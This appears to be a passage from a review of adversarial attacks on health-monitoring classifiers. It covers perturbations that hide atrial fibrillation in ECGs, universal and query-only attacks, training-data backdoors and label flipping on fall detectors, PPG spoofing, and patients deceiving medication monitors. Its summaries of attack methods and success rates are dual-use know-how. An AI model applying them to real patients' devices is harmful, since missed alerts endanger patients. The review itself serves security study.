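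Han and colleagues suggested that people resist these changes because they read coarse features of an ECG, such as the time between beats, which a small perturbation barely changes. The network had apparently learned to rely on finer detail. *Adversarial Robustness in Biomedical Time-Series Models*, a 2026 master's thesis from the University of Texas at Arlington, compared perturbations of different frequencies on another well-known set of heart recordings and found that slow ones did the most damage. A filter that removes rapid noise would therefore leave the most harmful changes in place.

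Smooth perturbations have been a standard test since Nature Medicine published the experiment as *Deep learning models for electrocardiograms are susceptible to adversarial attack* (2020). *CPR* (2025), a paper on making ECG classifiers more robust, still describes them as a severe threat. However, Medical Xpress' *Deep learning electrocardiogram devices found to be susceptible to adversarial attack* (2020) reports the researchers' caveat that a hacker would need direct access to the ECG data, which is unlikely in practice.

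### Perturbations prepared in advance

In *ECGadv*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2020) attacked a different network on the same recordings. The network was a public reconstruction of a 34-layer model that other researchers had reported to match cardiologists. The team used only the 6,081 recordings that the network classified correctly. Of these, 447 showed atrial fibrillation, compared with 758 in the full set, so the network apparently misread about two in five fibrillation recordings without any attack.

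Instead of fixing a budget and doing as much harm as it allowed, the team looked for the least noticeable change that would produce a chosen wrong answer. Their program minimised

D(δ) + c · f(x + δ),

where f is zero once the classifier gives the chosen answer and positive until then, c sets the balance between the two aims, and D measures how noticeable the perturbation is. The usual choice for D is the sum of the squared changes. This suits pictures better than line graphs, in which a few small spikes add little to the sum but catch the eye at once. Chen and colleagues used the variance of the differences between neighbouring samples:

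D(δ) = var(δᵢ − δᵢ₋₁)

A perturbation that only raises the whole trace, or tilts it at a steady slope, scores zero. A jagged one scores high.

With this measure, all 360 attempts to disguise atrial fibrillation as a normal rhythm succeeded. With squared changes, 97.22% did. These rates are not directly comparable with the 74% that Han and colleagues reported, because this attack had no fixed limit on the size of the change. Without a limit, a program can keep enlarging the change until the classifier mislabels the recording, so near-perfect success is expected. The more important test is whether people notice the change.

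Three cardiologists classified 12 original recordings and 36 altered versions of them. They gave every altered version the same diagnosis as its original. They noticed some of the perturbations but attributed them to instrument noise. Only three of the originals showed atrial fibrillation, so this is little evidence about the class that matters most for a missed event.

Each of these perturbations was made for a single recording, but attacking a live signal requires a perturbation prepared in advance. Chen and colleagues wanted to test this physically but lacked the equipment, so they simulated the difficulties on a computer. An attacker would not know exactly when the monitor starts recording, so they searched for a perturbation that worked on average over many random shifts in time. Monitors filter out very slow drift and the hum of mains electricity, so they also removed those frequencies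 from the perturbation during the search.

The team computed each perturbation from a single recording and added it to 100 other recordings of the same class, shifting it to 200 random positions. Perturbations designed to make atrial fibrillation look normal succeeded more than 99.9% of the time, even after filtering. The lowest success rate for any pair of classes was 97.45%. A universal perturbation for ECGs is therefore possible, at least for an attacker who has the model.

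However, the team had set a minimum as well as a maximum size for the perturbations so that they would work on unfamiliar recordings. The cardiologists saw only perturbations made for single recordings. *ECGadv* therefore has evidence that cardiologists accept some perturbations and that others work on many people, but not that any perturbation meets both conditions.

In a further test, Chen and colleagues altered only part of each recording, since a shorter attack is less likely to be noticed. Success rates usually dropped sharply, but they dropped more slowly for attacks meant to fake atrial fibrillation, probably because the network labels a whole recording as fibrillation if any part of it looks irregular. Hiding fibrillation requires altering every irregular stretch, rather than the few seconds that may be enough to fake it.

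### Attacks that see only the diagnosis

Both teams gave the attacker the model's weights. Most outsiders would see at best the final diagnosis, without a probability. Two later experiments tested what an attacker could do with only that diagnosis.

In *Hard-Label Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Deep Electrocardiogram Classifier*, Lam, Quan and colleagues (2020) made a fibrillation recording pass as normal by starting with another person's recording, which the classifier had correctly classified as normal. Their program changed this recording in small random steps to make it more like the fibrillation recording, and undid any step that changed the classification. Eventually the result looked almost exactly like the fibrillation recording, but the classifier still classified it as normal. As in the earlier work, the first attempts were jagged, so the team smoothed each random step.

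They ran this on 120 pairs of recordings, ten for each combination of a true class and a false one. An attempt counted as a success if the network assigned the false class and two physicians still assigned the true one. Of the attempts, 98.3% succeeded, including all ten that tried to make atrial fibrillation look normal. Both failures were attempts to make other arrhythmias look like noise. The final perturbations were also smaller on average than those the *ECGadv* method produced for the same pairs.

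A successful attack took an average of 31,564 queries per recording. If every query required a new 30-second recording, altering one ECG would take about 11 days of continuous recording. An attacker who could upload files to a cloud service would be much faster, unless the service detected the tens of thousands of nearly identical ECGs.

In *Adversarial Evasion Attacks to Deep Neural Networks in ECR Models*, Nemoto, Rajapaksha and Perouli (2022) tried a more efficient search on a replica of another well-known arrhythmia network. The replica was about 91% accurate. Their program also started from a recording that already had the desired label. It blended this with the victim's recording in varying proportions to find the point where the diagnosis changed. It then tried a batch of random changes at that point, used the network's answers to work out which direction led further into the wrong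 class, took a step that way and started blending again.

Every finished recording fools the classifier by construction, so how closely it resembles the original is more informative than a success rate. Nemoto and colleagues measured this as the straight-line distance between the two lists of numbers. The median distance was 42.8 with at most 2,500 queries, 40.0 with 5,000, 24.0 with 10,000 and 19.7 with 15,000, although the 10,000-query batch had only 19 recordings. The team judged distances below 10 practically invisible, a level that the best example in every batch reached but the typical example did not. When the team compared median examples with the originals side by side, the changes were noticeable at the two lower query limits but could pass for ordinary noise at the two higher ones.

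No cardiologist looked at these recordings, and the researchers' own impression is a weak substitute. The experiment is more useful for showing how much work an attack takes. In the luckier cases, thousands of queries produced a convincing alteration that worked on one recording of one person. To hide a rhythm lasting for days, an attacker would have to repeat this process for each new recording or find a perturbation that works on all of them.

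### One perturbation for every patient

In *SCAR*, Jia and Liao (2025) made the most ambitious search for such a perturbation. They held that tiny universal perturbations fail on ECGs because heartbeats differ too much from person to person, so they allowed visible changes and tried to make them look like disease. They thought a cardiologist would dismiss odd jitter as a technical fault but might believe a familiar sign of illness.

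The method builds up one perturbation using gradients from recordings across a whole dataset. Before each update, it smooths the gradient and removes fast components, so the perturbation can only grow in shapes that a heart might plausibly produce. It also limits the perturbation's size separately for each electrode position. For comparison, Jia and Liao computed a universal perturbation with an older method and applied the same filter and size limits afterwards. The percentages below are the shares of recordings on which each perturbation fooled the classifier.

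| Classifier and data | Filtered afterwards | SCAR |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network used to build the perturbation | 80.27% | 82.46% |
| ResNet (a deeper convolutional network), same data | 16.60% | 58.09% |
| Hybrid of a convolutional network and a transformer, same data | 34.78% | 30.95% |
| Convolutional network, CPSC2018 data | 25.26% | 29.20% |
| Convolutional network, Chapman-Shaoxing data | 31.12% | 35.38% |

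In the top row, the attacker has the model, and the new method adds almost nothing. The other rows are closer to an outsider's situation. There, success fell to between 29% and 35% with one exception, and the simpler method did better on the hybrid. The ResNet result shows that a perturbation can still work on a different model, but an attacker could not know beforehand whether the victim's monitor behaved like the ResNet or like the hybrid.

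The attack's success also depended on the quality of the data. When Jia and Liao built the perturbation from the Chapman-Shaoxing recordings, which contain a lot of rapid noise, it fooled the classifier on only 8.41% of the CPSC2018 recordings. They think a network trained on noisy data learns to ignore small local changes, which leaves an attacker less to exploit. If that is right, classifiers trained on noisy recordings from real wearers could be harder to fool than those trained on clean hospital data, but nobody has tested this on a wearable.

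*SCAR* is weaker evidence for missed events than for false alarms. Of the successful attacks, 90.2% produced a heart attack diagnosis, although the program was not set to target one. The perturbation raised part of the trace after each main spike, which is a classic sign of a heart attack. If the 90.2% applies to the source model, about 8% of recordings moved to other wrong classes, only one of which is "normal". Such an attack would rarely suppress a real alert, but it would send ambulances to healthy people, which could delay help for others.

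The recordings came from 12-lead hospital machines, and the method allowed its largest changes on the chest electrodes, which a watch doesn't have. The claim that the forgeries would deceive doctors also needs better support. Jia and Liao report that cardiologists found the changes consistent with disease, but they don't give the number of cardiologists or their error rate.

An attacker who can corrupt the training data can choose a pattern and train the classifier to respond to it, rather than search for a universal one. *SoK* (2024), a study of security risks in healthcare AI, tested this on the type of 13-layer network that Han and colleagues attacked. The researchers added a short wave to some of the training recordings and labeled them falsely. When they corrupted 5% of the training set with a wave that covered only 2% of each recording, the network gave the attacker's intended answer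 on 97.67% of recordings that contained the wave. Its accuracy on clean recordings barely changed, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have exposed the tampering. When they corrupted only 1% of the training set with the same wave, the attack failed completely.

One contributor among thousands would struggle to supply 5% of a large maker's training data. The attacker would also have to add the wave to the victim's signal later, so this kind of poisoning still requires access to the monitor or its data.

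### Pulse sensors and foundation models

Smartwatches use PPG for routine background checks for atrial fibrillation, but only a few published attacks target PPG rhythm detectors. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Liquid Crystal Mimics Your Heart* that no earlier study had examined the security of PPG health systems. Their attack used a device that imitates a pulse by varying the light that reaches the sensor. They tested it on sensors that nobody was wearing, producing pulses with either the irregular timing of atrial fibrillation or the steady timing of a healthy heart. A classifier that used 68 measures of heartbeat variability identified the fake pulses as the intended rhythm in up to 96.7% of trials.

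This is a forged signal rather than an adversarial example, because the classifier correctly classified the pulse it received, whether irregular or steady. The high success rate therefore shows that the sensor cannot recognise a fake pulse, but it provides very little evidence about whether a small perturbation could change the classification of a real one.

Unlike Ono and colleagues, Wang and colleagues consider an attack by a relative or carer who hopes to inherit and interferes with the readings while the victim sleeps. The interference could stop the device from detecting atrial fibrillation. They expect the harm to come indirectly, through a missed diagnosis.

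Whether smooth perturbations would work on PPG probably depends on the classifier's input. Apple's background check, for example, uses the times between beats, so a small change to the height of the pulse wave makes no difference unless it shifts a beat or makes the software miss one. A network that takes the pulse wave itself as input gives an attacker more to exploit. *Trustworthy deep domain adaptation for wearable photoplethysmography signal analysis* (2026) describes such a network, trained to detect atrial fibrillation in almost unprocessed PPG, but it studies how to handle noise and uncertainty and does not test attacks.

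*Digital and Physical-World Attacks on Remote Pulse Detection* (2021) describes the closest example of a digital attack on an optical pulse reading. Faint changes to videos of 11 people's faces caused a network that estimates the pulse from skin colour to report a rhythm chosen by the attacker. The result shows that networks that read the pulse from light can be fooled, but the network tested did not make diagnoses.

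Even less is known about ECG foundation models, which are large networks that learn general features from big collections of ECGs and are then adapted to particular diagnoses. *Benchmarking ECG FMs* (Al-Masud, Lopez Alcaraz and Strodthoff, 2026) compared eight of them on 26 clinical tasks to find which designs generalise best and how many labelled examples each needs. Its stated questions did not include attacks. *Inversion from ECG Foundation Model* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2026) did test an attack, which reconstructed patients' ECGs from the compact summaries that a cloud service returns. This is a serious breach of privacy, but it doesn't cause a monitor to miss anything.

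The gap matters because foundation models could make it easier for attacks to transfer between monitors. If several makers built their monitors on the same public model, an attacker could download it and study most of each product's network directly. It is still unclear how well an attack would work after each maker had adjusted the model.

### From an altered file to a missed alert

A monitor combines many classifications before it alerts anyone, a step that none of these experiments included. This step can greatly help or hinder an attack. Suppose an attacker could turn an irregular reading into a regular one 74% of the time, a figure taken from Han and colleagues' overall success rate on ECGs, and that each attempt succeeded or failed independently.

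Consider first a watch with Apple's counting rule, worn by someone in constant atrial fibrillation. After one irregular reading gets past the attacker, four more have to get past before the attacker hides two. The probability of this is

0.26⁴ × (1 + 4 × 0.74) ≈ 0.018,

so the count would reset about 98 times in 100. The watch would keep trying, however. If a new count began twice a day, the wearer would have an even chance of a notification within about 19 days. The attack would cause a delay of weeks, not permanent silence.

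Suppressing every detection is much harder on a monitor that records continuously. The system that Rantula and colleagues tested judged ten-second windows and kept any detection that lasted three windows in a row. If an attacker hid the same 74% of the 8,640 windows in a day, runs of three or more unhidden windows would still occur more than 100 times. To bring this below one a day, the attacker would have to hide over 95% of windows.

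These calculations are only illustrative, because they apply one ECG network's success rate, pooled over all classes, to two other systems. They also assume that readings are independent, which is doubtful because recordings from one person resemble each other. A perturbation may work on almost every window from one wearer and on almost none from another. The calculations still show why a success rate per recording cannot be read as a rate of missed alerts. Hiding three readings in four would reset nearly every count on the watch but would have almost no effect on the continuous monitor.

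These experiments also did not test streaming data. Chen and colleagues simulated time shifts, which imitate part of streaming, but they still used stored recordings, and their perturbation never passed through skin, electrodes or a radio link.

Human reviewers saw the altered recordings in several of these studies, but only as participants in a test. Their answers therefore don't show what would happen at a monitoring service where technicians see only what the algorithm has flagged.

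The choice of diseases also limits how far these results apply to emergencies. Most of the single-lead experiments used the 2017 competition recordings, which have only four labels: normal, atrial fibrillation, other rhythm and noise. Atrial fibrillation raises the risk of stroke over months and years, so a hidden episode usually delays a doctor's appointment. The experiments had no separate class for any rhythm that kills within minutes and needs an ambulance at once.

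## Computer experiments on movement recordings and falls

No published experiment appears to have measured how often an adversarial attack makes a wearable monitor miss a fall, so the evidence so far is indirect. Researchers have attacked many classifiers that use accelerometer data, but those classifiers identify everyday activities such as walking, sitting and climbing stairs. A test on falls would not be hard to set up. SisFall, the collection of simulated falls and everyday movements on which Villa and Casilari trained their detectors, is public, and the methods that fool ECG classifiers also fool movement classifiers.

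In papers on fall detection, "adversarial" usually describes a way of training the detector. Two studies used such training, but neither attacked the finished detector. *Domain-adaptive Fall Detection Using Deep Adversarial Training* (2020) addresses the problem that a detector trained on phones at the waist works less well with a sensor on the thigh. One network extracts features from the signal, and another learns to identify which position they came from. The first is trained to make that identification fail, so the detector depends less on where people wear the sensor. In *Spatio-Temporal Adversarial Learning for Detecting Unseen Falls*, Khan, Nogas and Mihailidis (2019) similarly trained two networks against each other on video. One learned to reconstruct footage of normal activities, so that a fall, which was absent from its training data, would stand out as an anomaly.

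### Tracing a claim about fall detectors

*Temporal Adversarial Attacks on Time Series and Reinforcement Learning Systems* reports that recent work has shown that perturbations can manipulate fall detectors, with possibly life-threatening delays for elderly patients. The survey also gives the example of an attack that disables the emergency response by making a fall look like sitting. It cites only *Exploiting Security Issues in Human Activity Recognition Systems (HARSs)* (Sakka, Liagkou and Stylios, 2023) for both claims.

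Sakka and colleagues designed a way to secure communications between the parts of an activity-recognition system. The platform that collects a patient's data and the service that runs the classifier exchange digital certificates to prove their identities and set up an encrypted connection. The service then returns the recognised activity only if the platform's certificate matches the one recorded in its access token. The paper describes the keys, certificates and tokens in detail but doesn't describe any experiment on a classifier.

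Its predecessor, *Security and Privacy Vulnerabilities in Human Activity Recognition systems* (Liagkou, Sakka and Stylios, 2022), doesn't contain an experiment either. Liagkou and colleagues started from a security flaw in a working system that sends patients' readings to the cloud. They listed ways an intruder could get between the phone and the cloud platform to read or alter the data, and proposed encryption, digital signatures and an authorisation protocol to prevent this. They left testing the proposal to future work.

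Both papers are relevant to the risk because an intruder who can alter readings on their way to a cloud classifier has the access that attackers are assumed to have in most adversarial experiments. But Liagkou and colleagues were trying to keep such an intruder out, and did not test what a perturbation would do to a fall detector. The experiments on everyday activities make the survey's claim plausible but don't demonstrate it.

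### How far accuracy drops

The survey's figures for everyday activities are better supported. It reports that attacks cut a deep neural network's accuracy from 95.1% to 3.4% and a convolutional network's from 93.1% to 16.8%. Sah and Ghasemzadeh (2019) give the same numbers in *Adar*, but they attribute them to "simple evasion attacks", whereas the survey names FGSM. In Sah's account of *Adar*, an attack that takes repeated small steps, much like PGD, lowered the convolutional network's accuracy more than FGSM did at the same budget, so the 16.8% may come from that attack.

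The recordings came from 30 people performing six activities, and the attacker had full knowledge of the model. The convolutional network took the signal itself as input, while the deep network took 561 features, or summary measures, computed from each 2.56-second window. An attacker who alters the signal cannot set these features independently, because they all depend on the same readings. The drop to 3.4% is therefore a less realistic estimate of the danger than the drop to 16.8%.

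A drop in accuracy also counts every mistake equally. Confusing sitting with standing lowers accuracy as much as confusing running with lying down, although a carer might not mind the first mistake at all. Neither figure shows how often an attack can hide an emergency.

### Attacks built on somebody else's model

An outside attacker will rarely have the victim's model. In *Adversarial Transferability in Wearable Sensor Systems*, Sah and Ghasemzadeh (2020) tested how well a perturbation built on one model, person, body position or dataset works on another. They used three sets of recordings. The UCI set comes from 30 people who wore a phone at the waist, and the MHealth set comes from ten volunteers who wore sensors on the chest, right wrist and left ankle. For the Daily Log set, seven people carried a phone and a smartwatch during their normal routines.

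An untargeted attack succeeded if the victim's classifier gave any wrong answer. A targeted attack had to make the classifier give one chosen answer, usually "sitting", which an attacker would also want a monitor to report after a fall. The team first built attacks on a deep network and tried them on five other types of classifier trained on the same data. The table shows the range of success across those five types for the repeated-step attack.

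| Recordings | Any wrong answer | "Sitting" |
|---|---|---|
| UCI | 84–90% | 25–42% |
| MHealth | 80–86% | 5–72% |
| Daily Log | 52–80% | 0.1–6% |

The conditions favored the attacker. The attacks altered computed features instead of the signal, and they could change each feature by up to 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1, a quarter of its full range. Even so, attempts to produce "sitting" almost always failed on the recordings from daily life. Sah and Ghasemzadeh suggest that these recordings contain more noise, which nobody had filtered out, so different classifiers learned different things from them. They contrast these recordings with the other two datasets, which they say were recorded in a laboratory, although elsewhere they describe one of the two, MHealth, as recorded outside the laboratory.

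The base of these percentages is also unclear. The paper defines success as a share of all altered windows, but one classifier misclassified about 24% of unaltered UCI test windows, while the least transferable attack had a success rate of only 7.57% against it. The reported rates therefore probably exclude windows that the classifier got wrong before they were altered.

To test transfer between people, the team trained one convolutional network on half of the participants and another on the rest, this time using the signal itself. Untargeted attacks usually transferred from one network to the other, but targeted attacks did not transfer on any of the three datasets. The networks also often performed poorly on people they were not trained on. On the Daily Log set, a network trained on three people correctly classified only 25.28% of windows from the other four.

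Transfer between body positions varied more. Untargeted perturbations built on a wrist classifier made a chest classifier mislabel over 90% of windows, and targeted ones made it label up to 80% as the chosen activity. From chest to ankle, untargeted attacks succeeded on 0% to 40% of windows, and targeted success was close to zero. From ankle to wrist, untargeted attacks reached 98% success, but targeted ones failed. The survey's range of 0% to 80% for transfer between sensors matches these targeted results, but it credits the range to *Adar*.

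Sah and Ghasemzadeh attribute the pattern to distance, since the wrist and chest are closer together than either is to the ankle. They also argue that attacks transfer between classifiers that have learned similar features, and they check this similarity by testing one classifier on the other's unaltered data. The wrist and chest have little in common by that measure, as the chest classifier recognised only 23.58% of wrist windows, hardly more than the 19.89% of ankle windows that the wrist classifier recognised. Neither explanation accounts well for a targeted success rate of 80% in one case and zero in the other.

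The setup also differs from an attack on a person. The team apparently altered windows from one position and gave them to a classifier built for another, whereas a real attacker would perturb the signal from the device the victim was wearing.

Transferring attacks between datasets is the test closest to what an outside attacker would face, because watch manufacturers don't publish the recordings they train on. When the team built attacks on UCI data and tried them on an MHealth classifier, fewer than 1% of untargeted attempts succeeded at budgets of 0.1 and 0.25. Success rose to 40.23% only at a budget of 0.9, which lets each reading move by almost half the full range. Targeted attempts failed at every budget. Attacks built on the Daily Log set worked better against a UCI classifier, with up to 82.52% untargeted success at the largest budget, but targeted success never exceeded 12%. A later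 journal version, *Adversarial Transferability in Embedded Sensor Systems* (2024), likewise reports that transfer dropped sharply as the two datasets became less alike.

### Altering one sensor among several

Some monitoring systems combine readings from several parts of the body, and an attacker may control only one of the devices. Kurniawan, Ohsita and Murata (2022), in *Experiments on Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning Model Using Multimodal Sensors*, tested this with the chest, wrist and ankle devices in MHealth. Their attacker could read and change one device but neither see nor touch the other two. The altered readings at time t are

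x′ₜ = xₜ + B ∘ G(x̃₀, …, x̃ₜ).

Here x̃ stands for the readings from the compromised device, and G is a generator network that turns them into a perturbation. B is a list of ones and zeros that restricts the change to that device, and ∘ is item-by-item multiplication. To train G, the attacker estimates the other devices' readings, adds G's output, and adjusts G until the target classifier gives the chosen answer. This requires accurate knowledge of the classifier. Kurniawan and colleagues suggest that an attacker could reconstruct the classifier by querying the system, but they left attacks with an imperfect copy to later work.

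According to the 2026 survey, the attack succeeded 50% to 100% of the time, depending on the true activity and the attacker's target activity. For falls, the generator's speed may matter more than this variation in success. Unlike PGD, a trained generator produces a perturbation immediately, using only readings that have already arrived. An attacker could in principle leave it running until the wearer fell. It is unclear whether the attack would work during a fall, since the generator's training data contained none.

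*A Hybrid Optimization Framework for Sensor-Specific Targeted Adversarial Attacks*, a preprint from December 2025, reports higher success on the same recordings. Each attack alters only one of eight groups of readings, such as those from the ankle accelerometer, and the attacks target each of the 12 activities in turn. The method combines PGD with the kind of search for a minimal change that Chen and colleagues used on ECGs. It produced the chosen answer in 96.46% of attempts, which the preprint describes as an 8% improvement on PGD.

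However, according to the preprint's table of methods, the new attack could change each reading by up to 0.6, and PGD by only 0.2. This threefold difference might account for the whole improvement. The preprint is also inconsistent about which sensor is most vulnerable. Its abstract names accelerometers, with an attack success rate of 99.83%, but its list of contributions describes ECG sensors as more vulnerable than inertial sensors, which include accelerometers.

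In this experiment, attacks involving vigorous activities always succeeded, whereas success for sedentary activities ranged from 66% to 100% depending on the sensor. The experiment was organised around the activity that the attacker wanted, so the lower figures probably belong to attempts to make a window of sensor data look like rest. This may be relevant to falls, because someone hiding a fall would need to do the same.

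*STAR-RL* (2026) reports 95.20% success on MHealth, compared with 88.60% for PGD and 6.00% for FGSM. Its program learns by trial and reward to choose between attack methods as it goes. The program is also meant to concentrate the perturbation on gyroscopes and magnetometers (which sense magnetic fields), because their readings are naturally noisy. These sensors received 51.35% of the perturbation's energy, but they supply 12 of the 23 channels in MHealth, or 52%. If the classifier used every channel, spreading the perturbation evenly would have given them about the same share.

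None of these MHealth experiments tested falls, because the dataset doesn't contain any. Its volunteers stood, sat, lay down, walked, climbed stairs, cycled, jogged, ran and did exercises such as crouching and jumping. Landing from a jump somewhat resembles the impact of a fall, but Sah and Ghasemzadeh removed jumping from their analysis because it had too few samples.

### Why a fall is a different target

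Many fall detectors have only two answers, "fall" and "no fall", so any wrong answer about a fall is a missed event. Untargeted attacks on classifiers of everyday activities also count any wrong answer as a success, but many of these mistakes are easy to cause, such as taking sitting for standing. A hard fall differs much more from sitting quietly, so the high untargeted rates may exaggerate how easily an attack could hide a fall. The targeted rates don't match this case either, because they concern a choice among six or more activities.

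Duration matters too, because a longer event fills more windows. Suppose a classifier judges windows of 2.56 seconds and starts a new one every 1.28 seconds, as in *Adar*. A ten-minute walk then fills about 470 windows, and an attacker must alter nearly all of them to hide it. The moment of impact in a fall appears in only two. If an attack has a 90% chance of working on each window, independently of the others, it hides the impact in both windows 0.9² = 81% of the time. In a design like the one Villa and Casilari describe, where the detector judges a single window around the largest peak, the figure is 90%. The success rate per window is therefore much closer to the rate of missed events for falls than for heart rhythms.

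A monitor that misses a fall may also be unable to detect it later, because once a person has fallen and cannot get up, they soon produce the same signal as a person resting. A watch that misses atrial fibrillation in the morning, by contrast, can still detect it in the afternoon.

The attacker also gets only one opportunity, and would need either a generator that runs continuously or a universal perturbation. The 2026 survey cites a universal perturbation that worked more than 95% of the time against an activity-recognition radar system. Radar and WiFi systems measure how a moving body changes radio signals, and some are designed to detect falls. An attacker could interfere with them without touching the person. *IS-WARS*, which describes an attack on WiFi-based recognition, notes that ordinary interference from Bluetooth and similar signals can already disrupt such systems. But these attacks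 target activity recognition in general, and there is no published missed-fall rate for them either.

The impact of a fall gives a detector some protection, but mainly against false alarms. A hybrid detector of the kind that *Beyond Simulated Benchmarks* (2026) describes might, for example, run its learned classifier only on windows that reach a threshold of 3 g. Somebody sitting still produces a reading of about 1 g, so an attacker faking a fall would have to add at least 2 g to trigger the classifier, which a small perturbation could not do.

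A real fall with a peak of 5 g exceeds the threshold, and an attacker would have to remove more than 2 g at the right instant to prevent that. But the attacker can also let the window through and try to fool the classifier behind the threshold, which might take a much smaller change. The threshold therefore rules out false alarms caused by very small changes to the signal, but it doesn't rule out missed falls caused by such changes.

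Large impacts also make budgets harder to compare between experiments. Many researchers rescale their data so that the lowest reading becomes −1 and the highest 1. In recordings of gentle activities that span 4 g, a budget of 0.1 corresponds to 0.2 g. If the recordings include falls and span 16 g, the same budget corresponds to 0.8 g, which would be conspicuous in a recording of someone sitting still. A test on falls would need to state its budget in g and report the share of falls the detector missed before and after the attack.

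### Falls with the wrong label

An attacker who corrupts the training data doesn't have to predict when a fall will happen. In label flipping, the simplest form of data poisoning, the attacker changes the labels on the recordings but not the recordings themselves. *Label Flipping Data Poisoning Attack Against Wearable Human Activity Recognition System* (2022) opens with the example of a system that calls the emergency services when it detects a sudden fall. An attacker relabels training data so that the trained classifier mistakes a fall caused by a heart attack for sitting. Attackers have an opportunity to do this in mobile crowdsensing, where members of the public contribute recordings from their own devices.

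The paper uses the fall only as a motivating example. Its attack is untargeted, meaning that it is designed to reduce the classifier's overall accuracy, not to make it confuse falls with sitting. According to the 2026 survey, the attack succeeded against four types of classifier, including a neural network and a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. A device's maker can notice a general loss of accuracy more easily than a failure to detect one category of event.

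A simple model shows how a targeted version would work. Suppose that among all training windows resembling a given one, a share q are real falls, and that the classifier reports a fall when more than half of them carry that label. If the attacker relabels a share p of the falls as sitting, the share still labelled "fall" is

q(1 − p).

Label flipping would hide the gentler falls first. For a clear fall with q = 0.9, the attacker has to relabel more than 44% of the falls to push that value below one half. For an ambiguous fall with q = 0.6, such as a slow slide off a chair, relabeling 17% is enough.

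Those percentages refer only to falls, which may be a tiny part of the data. In a training set of 30,000 windows with 300 falls, relabelling half of the falls changes 150 labels, or 0.5% of the total. Overall accuracy would hardly reveal the damage, because a classifier that missed every fall in a test set with the same proportions would still be 99% accurate. Testing the detector on falls with trustworthy labels would reveal it.

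An ordinary contributor might struggle to reach even 150 labels, because device makers such as Google also stage their own falls. The people who label such recordings, or a contractor who trains the model, would have a better opportunity to do so.

*Securing Contrastive mmWave-based Human Activity Recognition against Adversarial Label Flipping* (Singha, Bi and colleagues, 2024) considers both these insiders and outsiders who supply mislabelled data. The experiments used 10,650 recordings from 25 volunteers and a radar that recognises six hand gestures. One attack flips labels at random, another swaps the labels of gestures that follow different paths, and a third swaps the labels of gestures that follow the same path in opposite directions, such as push and pull. The similarity of the paths strongly affected how well an attack worked.

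The experiment included no falls, but it illustrates why reviewers can miss false labels on sensor data. Singha and colleagues point out that push and pull are much harder to tell apart in a radar image than a cat and a dog are in a photograph. The same is probably true of an accelerometer trace, where a reviewer without video might be unable to tell whether somebody fell onto a sofa or just sat down heavily.

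More recent work, such as *Dynamic Black-box Backdoor Attacks on IoT Sensory Data* (2025), studies backdoors instead of flipped labels. A backdoor responds to a trigger, such as the short wave that researchers planted in ECG training data, so the attacker would have to get the trigger into the wearer's signal around the time of the fall. Flipped labels need no trigger, but they affect everyone who wears the device.

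## Medication monitors and patients who deceive them

A dose monitor can't detect a missed pill directly, so it detects signs that the patient took one, and sends a reminder or alerts a carer if no sign appears by the agreed time. It logs each sign, such as the opening of a pill bottle, with its date and time as an adherence event. (Adherence means taking a medicine as prescribed.) If the monitor logs an event when the patient swallowed nothing, which is a false positive, it sends no alert about the missed dose. A fall detector, by contrast, misses a fall through a false negative.

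Patients sometimes want a dose monitor to be wrong, whereas people who wear a fall detector usually want it to work. Researchers have caught many patients deceiving dose monitors.

### From an opened bottle to a recorded dose

Every kind of dose monitor measures one thing and takes another for granted.

| Monitor | What it measures | What remains an assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Electronic cap or pillbox | The time of each opening | The patient took out one dose and swallowed it |
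| Pill packet with hidden phone numbers | A call to the number under each dose | The caller swallowed the dose |
| Inhaler recorder | The time of each actuation (release of a puff) | The patient breathed the puff in |
| Smartwatch | Movements of the wrist | The hand held the medicine |
| Video app | Pictures of the patient showing and swallowing pills | The pills stayed down |
| Ingestible sensor | A signal sent when the sensor meets stomach fluid | The medicine went down with the sensor |

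With electronic pill caps, an opening usually does correspond to a dose. *Examining assumptions regarding valid electronic monitoring of medication therapy* asked kidney transplant patients to note when the two did not match. Of 249 patients with working caps, 155 reported at least one mismatch, but their corrections amounted to only 2.4% of the 44,761 recorded events. Many had taken a pill out early and swallowed it later. A trial of HIV-prevention pills in East Africa provides stronger evidence because it did not depend on patients' reports. According to *Adherence to Antiretroviral Prophylaxis for HIV Prevention*, the typical participant opened the bottle for 97.2% of doses. None of the 750 people given the drug caught HIV, compared with 14 of the 404 given a placebo. That difference would be very unlikely if many participants had been opening bottles without taking the pills.

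Phone calls are less reliable. Zary, Mohamed and colleagues (2024), in *The performance of digital technologies for measuring tuberculosis medication adherence*, reviewed 13 studies, four of them on the packets with hidden numbers. When checked against urine tests, the calls correctly identified 70% to 94% of patients who were taking their medicine, but only 0% to 61% of those who were not. Health workers can make the records less accurate by entering doses on patients' behalf. In an Indian study, *Measuring Tuberculosis Medication Adherence*, patients' own calls identified 70% of those whose urine contained no trace of the drug. The figure fell to 33% when the researchers included doses entered by staff, as the service does in practice.

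A smartwatch classifier may be trained on imitation doses. For *Monitoring Opioid-Use-Disorder Treatment Adherence Using Smartwatch Gesture Recognition* (2025), 16 students drank water from small bottles in place of methadone and put breath-freshening strips under their tongues in place of buprenorphine. The classifier scored 0.96 out of 1 for distinguishing these gestures from everyday ones, on a measure that combines sensitivity with the share of detections that are correct. But every "dose" in its training data was a movement without medicine, as a deceitful patient's would be. The researchers acknowledge that drinking water and drinking methadone from similar bottles involve identical wrist movements, and suggest that heart rate, location and time of day might help to distinguish them.

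An ingestible sensor comes closest to measuring a swallowed dose. Stomach fluid activates it, and a patch on the skin picks up its signal. Zary and colleagues found that such sensors detected at least 95% of doses taken under observation. A signal is weaker evidence that the patient took the drug if the sensor is in a separate tablet. In *Feasibility of an Ingestible Sensor-Based System for Monitoring Adherence to Tuberculosis Therapy*, researchers attached the sensors to inert tablets that patients swallowed alongside their drugs, so a patient at home could have swallowed the inert tablet and left the drugs. Putting the sensor inside the drug tablet prevents this.

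### Inhalers emptied before the appointment

The best-documented deception comes from the Lung Health Study, a five-year trial in smokers with mild to moderate airway obstruction. Researchers fitted the inhalers with a recorder that logged the date and time of every puff, and 101 participants did not know what it was for. *Unpredictability of deception in compliance with physician-prescribed bronchodilator inhaler use* (2000) reports that in the first year, 30 of the 101 fired their inhalers more than 100 times within three hours at least once. Most of these episodes came shortly before a clinic visit.

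The usual checks, self-reported use and canister weight, did not expose the dumping because both were about the same for participants who dumped doses as for the others. The recorder, however, showed that those who dumped doses had followed the schedule less closely. Age, smoking, lung function, symptoms and clinic did not predict who would dump doses.

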